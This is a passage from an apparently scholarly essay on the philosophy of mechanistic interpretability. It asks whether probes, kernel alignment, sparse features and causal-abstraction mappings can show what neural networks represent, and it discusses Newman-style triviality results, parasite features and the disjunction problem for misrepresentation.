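Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, had already done part of this. They fitted a probe for latitude and longitude to a small model, GPT-Neo, and asked the model to complete sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of". Then they changed the model's activity for the city's name step by step, moving the probe's reading either towards the city's true location or away from it. The model's accuracy fell to nearly zero when the reading moved away, but rose by only 0.18 percentage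 points when it moved closer.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to the best it could do. Another possible explanation is that the two changes differed in size. Steps towards the right location can get smaller as the error shrinks, while steps away from it can keep growing until they damage the activity in ways that have little to do with geography. In a related task, random changes made no difference, which is evidence against the idea that any disturbance would have the same effect. When Chen and colleagues pushed the activity for Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change the predicted country.

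Williams thinks this is the right kind of experiment but finds it incomplete, because Chen and colleagues changed only the match with real locations. A change that moves "Tokyo" towards Buenos Aires presumably also moves it towards words associated with South America. Chen and colleagues would have to compare the effect of this change with the effect of one aimed at the word statistics.

### What would count as a mistake?

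Williams also objects that the experiment counted an answer as correct if it was true. GPT-Neo had learned only to predict the next token in existing text. When its prediction was wrong, the training process changed its connections to make the actual token more likely, even if that token was part of a writer's geographical mistake.

On Shea's account, a system's tasks depend on which outcomes explain why its dispositions have lasted. Williams concludes that a model with only pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, succeeds when it produces probable text. Many chatbots have further training in which people compare pairs of answers and prefer those that are helpful and honest. A second network learns to predict these preferences, and its scores guide changes to the chatbot. Williams argues that such a model can have the task of giving true answers, because the truth of the answers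 raters preferred helps explain why they preferred them.

Suppose, to take his example, that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard yet. Neither model has had any new training, so both still output "Warsaw".

| Training | What success consists in | Is "Warsaw" a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | A likely continuation of the text | No, since most people still write "Warsaw" |
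| Pretraining and human feedback | An answer that fits the facts | Yes |

One could object that raters reward answers they believe, true or not. If most raters thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, the training would favour "Sydney". Perhaps, then, the chatbot's task is to say what raters will accept, rather than what is true. A similar choice arises over whether a frog's visual state represents food or small dark moving things. Williams can reply, as a teleosemanticist would, that raters' beliefs about capitals are usually true, and that this explains why the approved answers are so often right. That seems reasonable for capitals, which people can look up, but less so for questions whose answers raters cannot check independently.

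Knowing the task doesn't settle which match the model exploits, either. A pretrained model might represent the real capitals and use them to predict text. To continue a story in the voice of someone bad at geography, it could start from the true answer and then depart from it. A chatbot might give true answers by relying on word statistics alone. But Williams thinks training on human feedback gives us another reason to expect representations of the world, because such a model's success depends on the facts.

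### Comparing one network with another

Researchers who can't yet say what one model's patterns represent may still learn something by comparing models. Philosophers argued about such comparisons well before language models existed. From the 1980s, Paul Churchland defended the view that a concept's content depends on its position in a network's activation space, and that two concepts are similar in content if their positions are close. This view seemed to explain how people with different beliefs could have similar concepts, an explanation role theorists needed to reply to holism.

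Fodor and Lepore objected that positions in two spaces are comparable only if the spaces have the same dimensions. If one person's space has a dimension for brightness and another's has one for loudness, calling two points close is meaningless. But to say that both spaces have a dimension for brightness, we already need to know that something in one brain has the same content as something in the other. Nor can we match the dimensions by neuron, since no two brains have the same neurons.

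In *Conceptual similarity across sensory and neural diversity* (1998), Churchland answered that we can ignore the dimensions and compare the distances between points. We can illustrate this with the three colours from the earlier example and a second network that has an extra unit and uses its other two in the opposite order.

| Colour | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9, 0.5) |
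| Orange | (0.8, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.8, 0.5) |
| Green | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) |

The units of the two networks do not correspond by position, but the three distances are still about 0.22, 0.92 and 1.13. Churchland could also cite experiments by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who trained networks of different sizes to classify colours and found that the distances between patterns were similar from one network to another.

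This is a good way to compare two spaces without matching their dimensions, but it doesn't explain why either space is about colours. Three towns 22, 92 and 113 kilometres apart have almost the same pattern of distances. We know which points to pair because we showed both networks the same colours, so the comparison relies on what causes the activity as well as on its structure. Fodor and Lepore weren't persuaded, and published another reply in 1999.

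Researchers now make similar comparisons between much larger models. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become larger and more capable, their representations become more alike because they all approximate the structure of one underlying reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain that the evidence comes from kernel alignment. For a model *f*, the kernel *K<sub>f</sub>* is a table that gives the similarity of the model's activity for every pair of inputs. Two models *f* and *g* are aligned to the extent that, for inputs *x<sub>i</sub>* and *x<sub>j</sub>*,

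*K<sub>f</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *x<sub>j</sub>*) is similar to *K<sub>g</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *x<sub>j</sub>*).

Two models can be compared even if they have different numbers of units or take different kinds of input. For example, one can give pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then compare the tables. Huh and colleagues found that alignment increased as models improved. Their version of the measure is the share of an input's nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. Between vision and language models it reached only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that counts as strong alignment.

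Large models can also look aligned by accident. If two networks with *d* units each produce only random noise, their expected score on *n* inputs is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*) under a common measure, centred kernel alignment with a linear kernel. With 1,000 inputs, networks of 100 units score about 0.09, those of 1,000 units about 0.5 and those of 4,000 units about 0.8. In a wide random network, each input is very similar to itself and about equally unlike all the others, so any two such networks have nearly the same table of similarities between inputs.

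Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues, in a 2026 reanalysis, proved that the number of possible spurious correlations grows with model size. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the alignment effects behind the Platonic hypothesis disappeared. Some agreement in local structure remained, and they call their more modest conclusion "Aristotelian". Models may come to share some local relations that matter for their tasks without converging on a single picture of reality.

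Landau and Keren argue that even perfect alignment wouldn't show what models represent. Fodor's disjunction problem arises for a pair of models just as it does for one. If both respond to horses on dark nights as they do to cows, their alignment doesn't show whether either has made a mistake. Alignment also doesn't show whether the models match the world or their training data, much of which large language models share.

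A weaker reading of the Platonic hypothesis is that models converge on similar statistics of whatever produces their data. Landau and Keren's objection has little force against that reading, but it does apply to the conclusion that the models represent reality as it is. They think that to justify that conclusion, researchers would have to identify the vehicles in each model, explain how those vehicles contribute to success and failure, and find out what later parts of the model do with them.

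### From features to propositions

Many researchers try to identify vehicles by breaking a model's activity into "features". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that "feature" sometimes means a part of the model, such as a direction in activation space, and sometimes a property of the input, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge. The distinction between vehicle and content separates these uses and shows that finding a direction is a different task from explaining why it stands for the bridge.

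The number of features may also depend on the method. One popular tool, a network called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild a model's activity from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. With different settings, it may split one feature into several more specific ones. Researchers often see this as a failure to find the model's true features. Williams and colleagues reply that there may be no single correct way to divide a model, since different divisions can be useful for predicting its behaviour, controlling it or detecting deception.

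David Chalmers raised a further problem in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Even a complete and correct list of a model's active features may leave open which propositions the model represents. Suppose a model is reading about a metro line, and its features for station A, station B and "busier than" are all active. The list is the same whether the model represents A as busier than B or B as busier than A. If features for "open" and "closed" are also active, the list doesn't show which station the model represents as open and which as closed.

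A list of features also omits the model's attitude to a proposition, such as whether the model treats it as true, as something a character believes, as a supposition or as a goal. Chalmers thinks that explaining a system's behaviour often requires both the proposition and the attitude, as it does with people. He therefore proposes "thought logging", a running record of what a system believes, wants and considers likely, as a long-term aim.

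Probes can help with particular propositions. A researcher could train one to predict whether, according to the text, station A is busier than station B, and the order of the stations would matter. But the researcher has to choose each proposition in advance, and a successful probe may rely on information that the model doesn't use. To establish that the model itself distinguishes "A is busier than B" from "B is busier than A", we would need to see how it combines the features and whether changing the combination changes what it infers.

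## Can a mapping onto an algorithm show what a network represents?

To see how a network combines its features, researchers can propose a simple algorithm for a task and check whether interfering with the network has the effects the algorithm predicts. If changes to the algorithm's steps and the corresponding changes to the network's activity always have matching effects, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this idea to explain what it takes for a brain or network to carry out a computation. Its main example is a task psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees.

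### Two pairs and one relation

The task is to decide whether two pairs of things show the same relation, which is either "same" or "different". The answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces, because the things in each pair are the same. It is also yes for a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown, because the things in each pair differ. It is no for two diamonds and a smile with a frown.

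A small circuit can do this. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1. *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> stand for the shapes in the first pair, and *A*<sub>3</sub> and *A*<sub>4</sub> for the faces in the second. The circuit has three gates, each of which gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they aren't:

- *B*<sub>1</sub> compares *A*<sub>1</sub> with *A*<sub>2</sub>;
- *B*<sub>2</sub> compares *A*<sub>3</sub> with *A*<sub>4</sub>;
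- *C* compares *B*<sub>1</sub> with *B*<sub>2</sub> and gives the answer.

*B*<sub>2</sub> is an intermediate variable that stands for "the second pair is the same". To test whether a network has anything like it, we run the circuit on two inputs, a base and a source. Then we run the circuit on the base again, but with *B*<sub>2</sub> fixed at the value it had for the source.

| Run | First pair | Second pair | *B*<sub>1</sub> | *B*<sub>2</sub> | *C* |
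|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Two diamonds | Two smiles | 1 | 1 | 1 (yes) |
| Source | Diamond and square | Smile and frown | 0 | 0 | 1 (yes) |
| Base, with *B*<sub>2</sub> from the source | Two diamonds | Two smiles | 1 | 0 | 0 (no) |

The circuit outputs yes for both inputs but no after the swap. If some part of a network plays the role of *B*<sub>2</sub>, copying that part's activity from the source run into the base run should also change the network's output to no. Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs. The intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

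More formally, let *τ* translate states of the network *N* into states of the circuit *M*, and let *ω* translate interventions on the network into interventions on the circuit. The circuit abstracts the network if, for every intervention *i* that *ω* covers,

*τ*(Run(*N<sub>i</sub>*)) = Run(*M*<sub>*ω*(*i*)</sub>).

We get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and apply it to the circuit.

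Geiger and colleagues give a small hand-built network as an example. Two of its units have the activities max(0, *x*<sub>3</sub> − *x*<sub>4</sub>) and max(0, *x*<sub>4</sub> − *x*<sub>3</sub>), where *x*<sub>3</sub> and *x*<sub>4</sub> are the inputs for the two faces. The activities are equal only when the faces are the same, so the two units together play the role of *B*<sub>2</sub>. Neither unit does so alone, since the first, for example, is 0 both when the faces match and when *x*<sub>4</sub> is larger.

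Training rarely produces such a neat match between units and variables. In a network that had learned the task, Geiger and others had earlier found no group of units that matched *B*<sub>2</sub>, but they did find a match when they rotated the activation space. For example, suppose a layer has two units and *B*<sub>2</sub> corresponds to the sum of their activities, while the difference between them carries something else. If the base gives (3, 1) and the source gives (1, 1), the swap has to change the sum from 4 to 2 and leave the difference at 2. The new activity is (2, 0), which neither input produces. A method called distributed alignment search finds such rotations by adjusting them until swaps have the predicted effects.

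Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have content. Given that, they think it natural to say that whatever matches *B*<sub>2</sub> means "the second pair is the same", because of its causes and effects. This view is close to conceptual role semantics, although they don't claim that causal role is all there is to content.

### Any network, any algorithm

Some translations are stranger than a rotation. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit, which never compares the faces separately. One gate compares the shapes, but nothing depends on its output. Another gate computes the answer from all four inputs. We can still work out the value of *B*<sub>2</sub> from these gates, because the faces are the same exactly when the two gates agree. So there is a translation under which this circuit also implements the first circuit. But to set *B*<sub>1</sub> to 0, we have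 to replace the gate that computes the answer with a different gate, rather than just change a value.

If any invertible translation is acceptable, the test excludes almost nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
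2. Different inputs produce different activity at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
4. The network is big enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The result covers swaps of the kind in the table, where the inserted activity comes from running the network on other inputs.

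The proof relies on a large supply of unused activity patterns, meaning patterns that no input produces. Countably many inputs produce only countably many patterns at a layer, but uncountably many patterns are possible if activity can take any real value. This leaves room for a mapping that records the whole input in every coordinate of the translated space. After a swap, the translated pattern contains information about both the base and the source, which is enough to determine what the algorithm would answer. The mapping pairs this pattern with an unused activity pattern that makes the network give that answer. In the shapes and faces task, the mapping compares *B*<sub>1</sub> with *B*<sub>2</sub>, whether or not the network does anything similar.

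A mapping can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such mappings, using a small three-layer network for the equality task. Non-linear mappings worked equally well in every layer, while linear ones worked less well in the third. The linear result alone might suggest that the network no longer represents the two comparisons there. The most complex mappings reached over 80 per cent intervention accuracy even when the network had random connections and no training. But for an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of mapping, probably because even the non-linear ones weren't powerful enough.

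They also tested language models from the Pythia family on identifying indirect objects. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has an intermediate variable for the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet non-linear mappings reached 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size.

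Simpler mappings worked better as training went on. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. A mapping with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Mappings with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear mappings came close only in the fully trained model.

The theorem doesn't apply to the random networks, because they don't solve the task. They raise a different worry, that a learned mapping can supply an ability the network lacks.

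### How far this is Newman's problem

Newman showed that any collection with enough members has a relation that matches a given structure. Similarly, the theorem implies that any suitable network with enough units has a mapping onto a given algorithm. These matches are uninformative because we may construct them however we like, so we need to specify which relations or mappings are allowed.

Putnam's argument that every physical system implements every finite automaton is a closer parallel. David Chalmers replied that a system implements a computation only if its parts have the right causal relations, including in circumstances that never arise. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, because its mappings preserve the effects of interventions.

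The comparison with Newman also fails here. His matching relation may be only a list of pairs, which nobody can use for anything, but the mappings in the theorem let an experimenter control the network. For every question about what the algorithm would answer if *B*<sub>2</sub> were 0, some change to the network produces that answer. The theorem also requires more than the right number of objects. A network that fails to distinguish two inputs, or gets the task wrong, doesn't satisfy its assumptions.

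Geiger and colleagues therefore accept even strange mappings as showing that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, but deny that every such claim explains much. This is a reasonable account of control, but it gives us little reason to attribute content. In the proof, the choice of activity to insert already depends on the algorithm's answer, so the network may contribute only the last step, from that activity to the output.

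### Would linear mappings be enough?

Most researchers allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. This restriction makes sense because the units in a network respond to weighted sums of earlier activity, so later layers can easily use a variable that corresponds to a direction in activation space. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear codes. Sutter and colleagues reply that a method that assumes linear codes can't show that networks use them.

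Linear mappings can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a language model that chooses between "is" and "are". Suppose a quantity *n* controls the verb, giving "is" when *n* is negative and "are" when it is positive. We add a unit *g* that is −1 after "the man" and 1 after "the woman", and connect it to nothing later in the model, so gender can't affect the verb through it. But we can translate *g* and *n* into the coordinates *u* = *g* and *w* = *n* − *g*, and swap only *u*.

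| Subject | *g* | *n* | *u* | *w* | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| The woman | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | is |
| The man, with *u* from "the woman" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | are |

In the last row, *w* stays at 0, so *n* must equal *g*, and the verb becomes plural. The reverse swap gives *n* = −3 and leaves the verb singular. The swaps suggest that feminine subjects take plural verbs in this model, though without a swap it outputs "is" after both genders. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. It joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output.

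They proved that an invertible linear mapping can do this whenever the two directions exist and the inputs form tight enough clusters. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough. In practice, they used rotations followed by a linear change to two coordinates, and found a strong link from gender to verb number in a real model, Pythia-1B.

People carry digits when they add. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add up to 11, so there is a 1 to carry. In 18 + 11 = 29, there isn't. If a network represents whether to carry, copying that representation from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 91 to 81. Sutter, Yao and colleagues learned a mapping that had this effect in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and it worked on sums they hadn't used to learn it. But the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction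 that changed the answer by ten. The corresponding directions for subject-verb agreement weren't at right angles.

They then removed the plane containing the two directions from the model's activity. Accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1. The model therefore hardly seems to need this plane for addition, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The swap shows what activity in the plane can do when an experimenter changes it, but an exploited correspondence in Shea's sense has to help explain what the system does without interference. Removing the activity tests that better, but researchers should do both.

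### Simplicity and new inputs

A more flexible rule is to prefer the simplest mapping that works. If only a complicated mapping works, the mapping may be doing the computation itself, as a complex probe may. The training results support this rule to some extent, since simple mappings succeeded only after the Pythia model had learned to do the task.

But it is hard to say how much more accurate a mapping must be to justify its added complexity. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear mappings followed the model's performance more closely than the accuracy of non-linear mappings did. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear codes, but say they can't justify this formally. Even the linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task themselves.

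Geiger and colleagues put more weight on predicting what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she uses the circuit, she should be able to do the task with shapes and arrows, because she only has to treat the arrows as values of *A*<sub>3</sub> and *A*<sub>4</sub>, and the rest of the circuit works as before. If she fails, whatever matched *B*<sub>2</sub> represented at most sameness of faces.

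A mapping that matches how a network works should help predict how the network will handle new inputs. In a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, linear mappings helped to predict how models would handle variants of a task. For instance, the task might be to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might give prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. By contrast, Sutter and colleagues' indirect-object mapping had low intervention accuracy when they tested it on names that weren't used to learn it.

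This seems the best of the three repairs, but the new cases have to differ enough from the old ones. Held-out examples of the same kind are too similar, because the mappings for random networks worked on new sentences with familiar names, and the mapping for carrying worked on new sums. Geiger and colleagues expect that the right limits on mappings will depend on the system, the task and how the system learns.

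Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks work in the same way. Without choosing an algorithm, they alter parts of each network that don't affect the task and compare the activity of the resulting variants. On a score from 0 to 1, models identifying indirect objects averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two families, and 0.13 between them. Such comparisons could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one, but they don't show what either model represents.

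### A smile and a smirk

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three criteria that a pattern of activity must meet to represent a property for a given task:

1. Information: the activity carries information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses this information to do the task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activity can misrepresent the property.

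A probe gives evidence for the first condition, and testing the second requires interventions. *B*<sub>2</sub> in the circuit meets all three conditions. Its value depends on whether the faces are the same, and the answer depends on its value. If we force it to 0 when both faces are smiling, its value is wrong and the circuit usually gives the wrong answer.

The case is less clear when a network makes a mistake that we did not cause. Suppose a network handles every pair of faces correctly except that it treats a smile and a smirk as the same. The circuit nearly fits this network, but another circuit with a variable *B*<sub>2</sub>\* fits it exactly. *B*<sub>2</sub>\* follows the same rule as *B*<sub>2</sub> except for this pair.

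| Second pair | *B*<sub>2</sub> | *B*<sub>2</sub>\* | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two smiles | Same | Same | Same |
| Smile and frown | Different | Different | Different |
| Smile and smirk | Different | Same | Same |

The network misrepresents the smile and smirk if it represents what *B*<sub>2</sub> does, but it never misrepresents anything if it represents what *B*<sub>2</sub>\* does. By the strict definition, it implements the circuit with *B*<sub>2</sub>\*. The disjunction problem has the same form, with "same expression, or a smile and a smirk" in place of "cow, or horse on a dark night".

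Harding's third criterion doesn't decide between *B*<sub>2</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub>\*, because an experimenter can force either to the wrong value equally easily. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the criterion because representation and misrepresentation don't explain success or failure by themselves, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for its own purposes. A researcher can perhaps identify a vehicle without the criterion, but *B*<sub>2</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub>\* could have the same vehicle, and she would still need to say which content it has.

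One reason to prefer *B*<sub>2</sub> is that it is simpler. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may generally predict more, and cite evidence that networks tend to learn compact solutions. Before anyone tests the network on a smirk, we also have no reason to choose the exception in *B*<sub>2</sub>\* over countless others. After the test, though, *B*<sub>2</sub>\* predicts better, because it implies that the network will give the same answer to a smirk tomorrow. Simplicity can make *B*<sub>2</sub> a better summary of the network, but a summary can be inaccurate without the network having made a mistake.

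The pattern of exceptions also matters. If the network treats every closed-mouth expression as a smile, the exceptions follow a simple rule. The network may then be correctly representing whether the mouths curve upwards, and not representing expressions at all.

A better reason to count the smirk as an error is that something corrects it. Geiger and colleagues mention that a larger system might treat the network's answer as wrong and push the network towards the simple circuit. This happens during training if the trainers label a smile and a smirk as different. Each time the network gets the pair wrong, training changes its connections so that *B*<sub>2</sub> fits better and *B*<sub>2</sub>\* fits worse.

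The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* asks for a standard of this kind, under which a system must misrepresent "by its own lights", not by an interpreter's. By that standard, if the trainers had given smiles and smirks the same label, *B*<sub>2</sub>\* would describe what the network had learned to do, and its answer would be correct.
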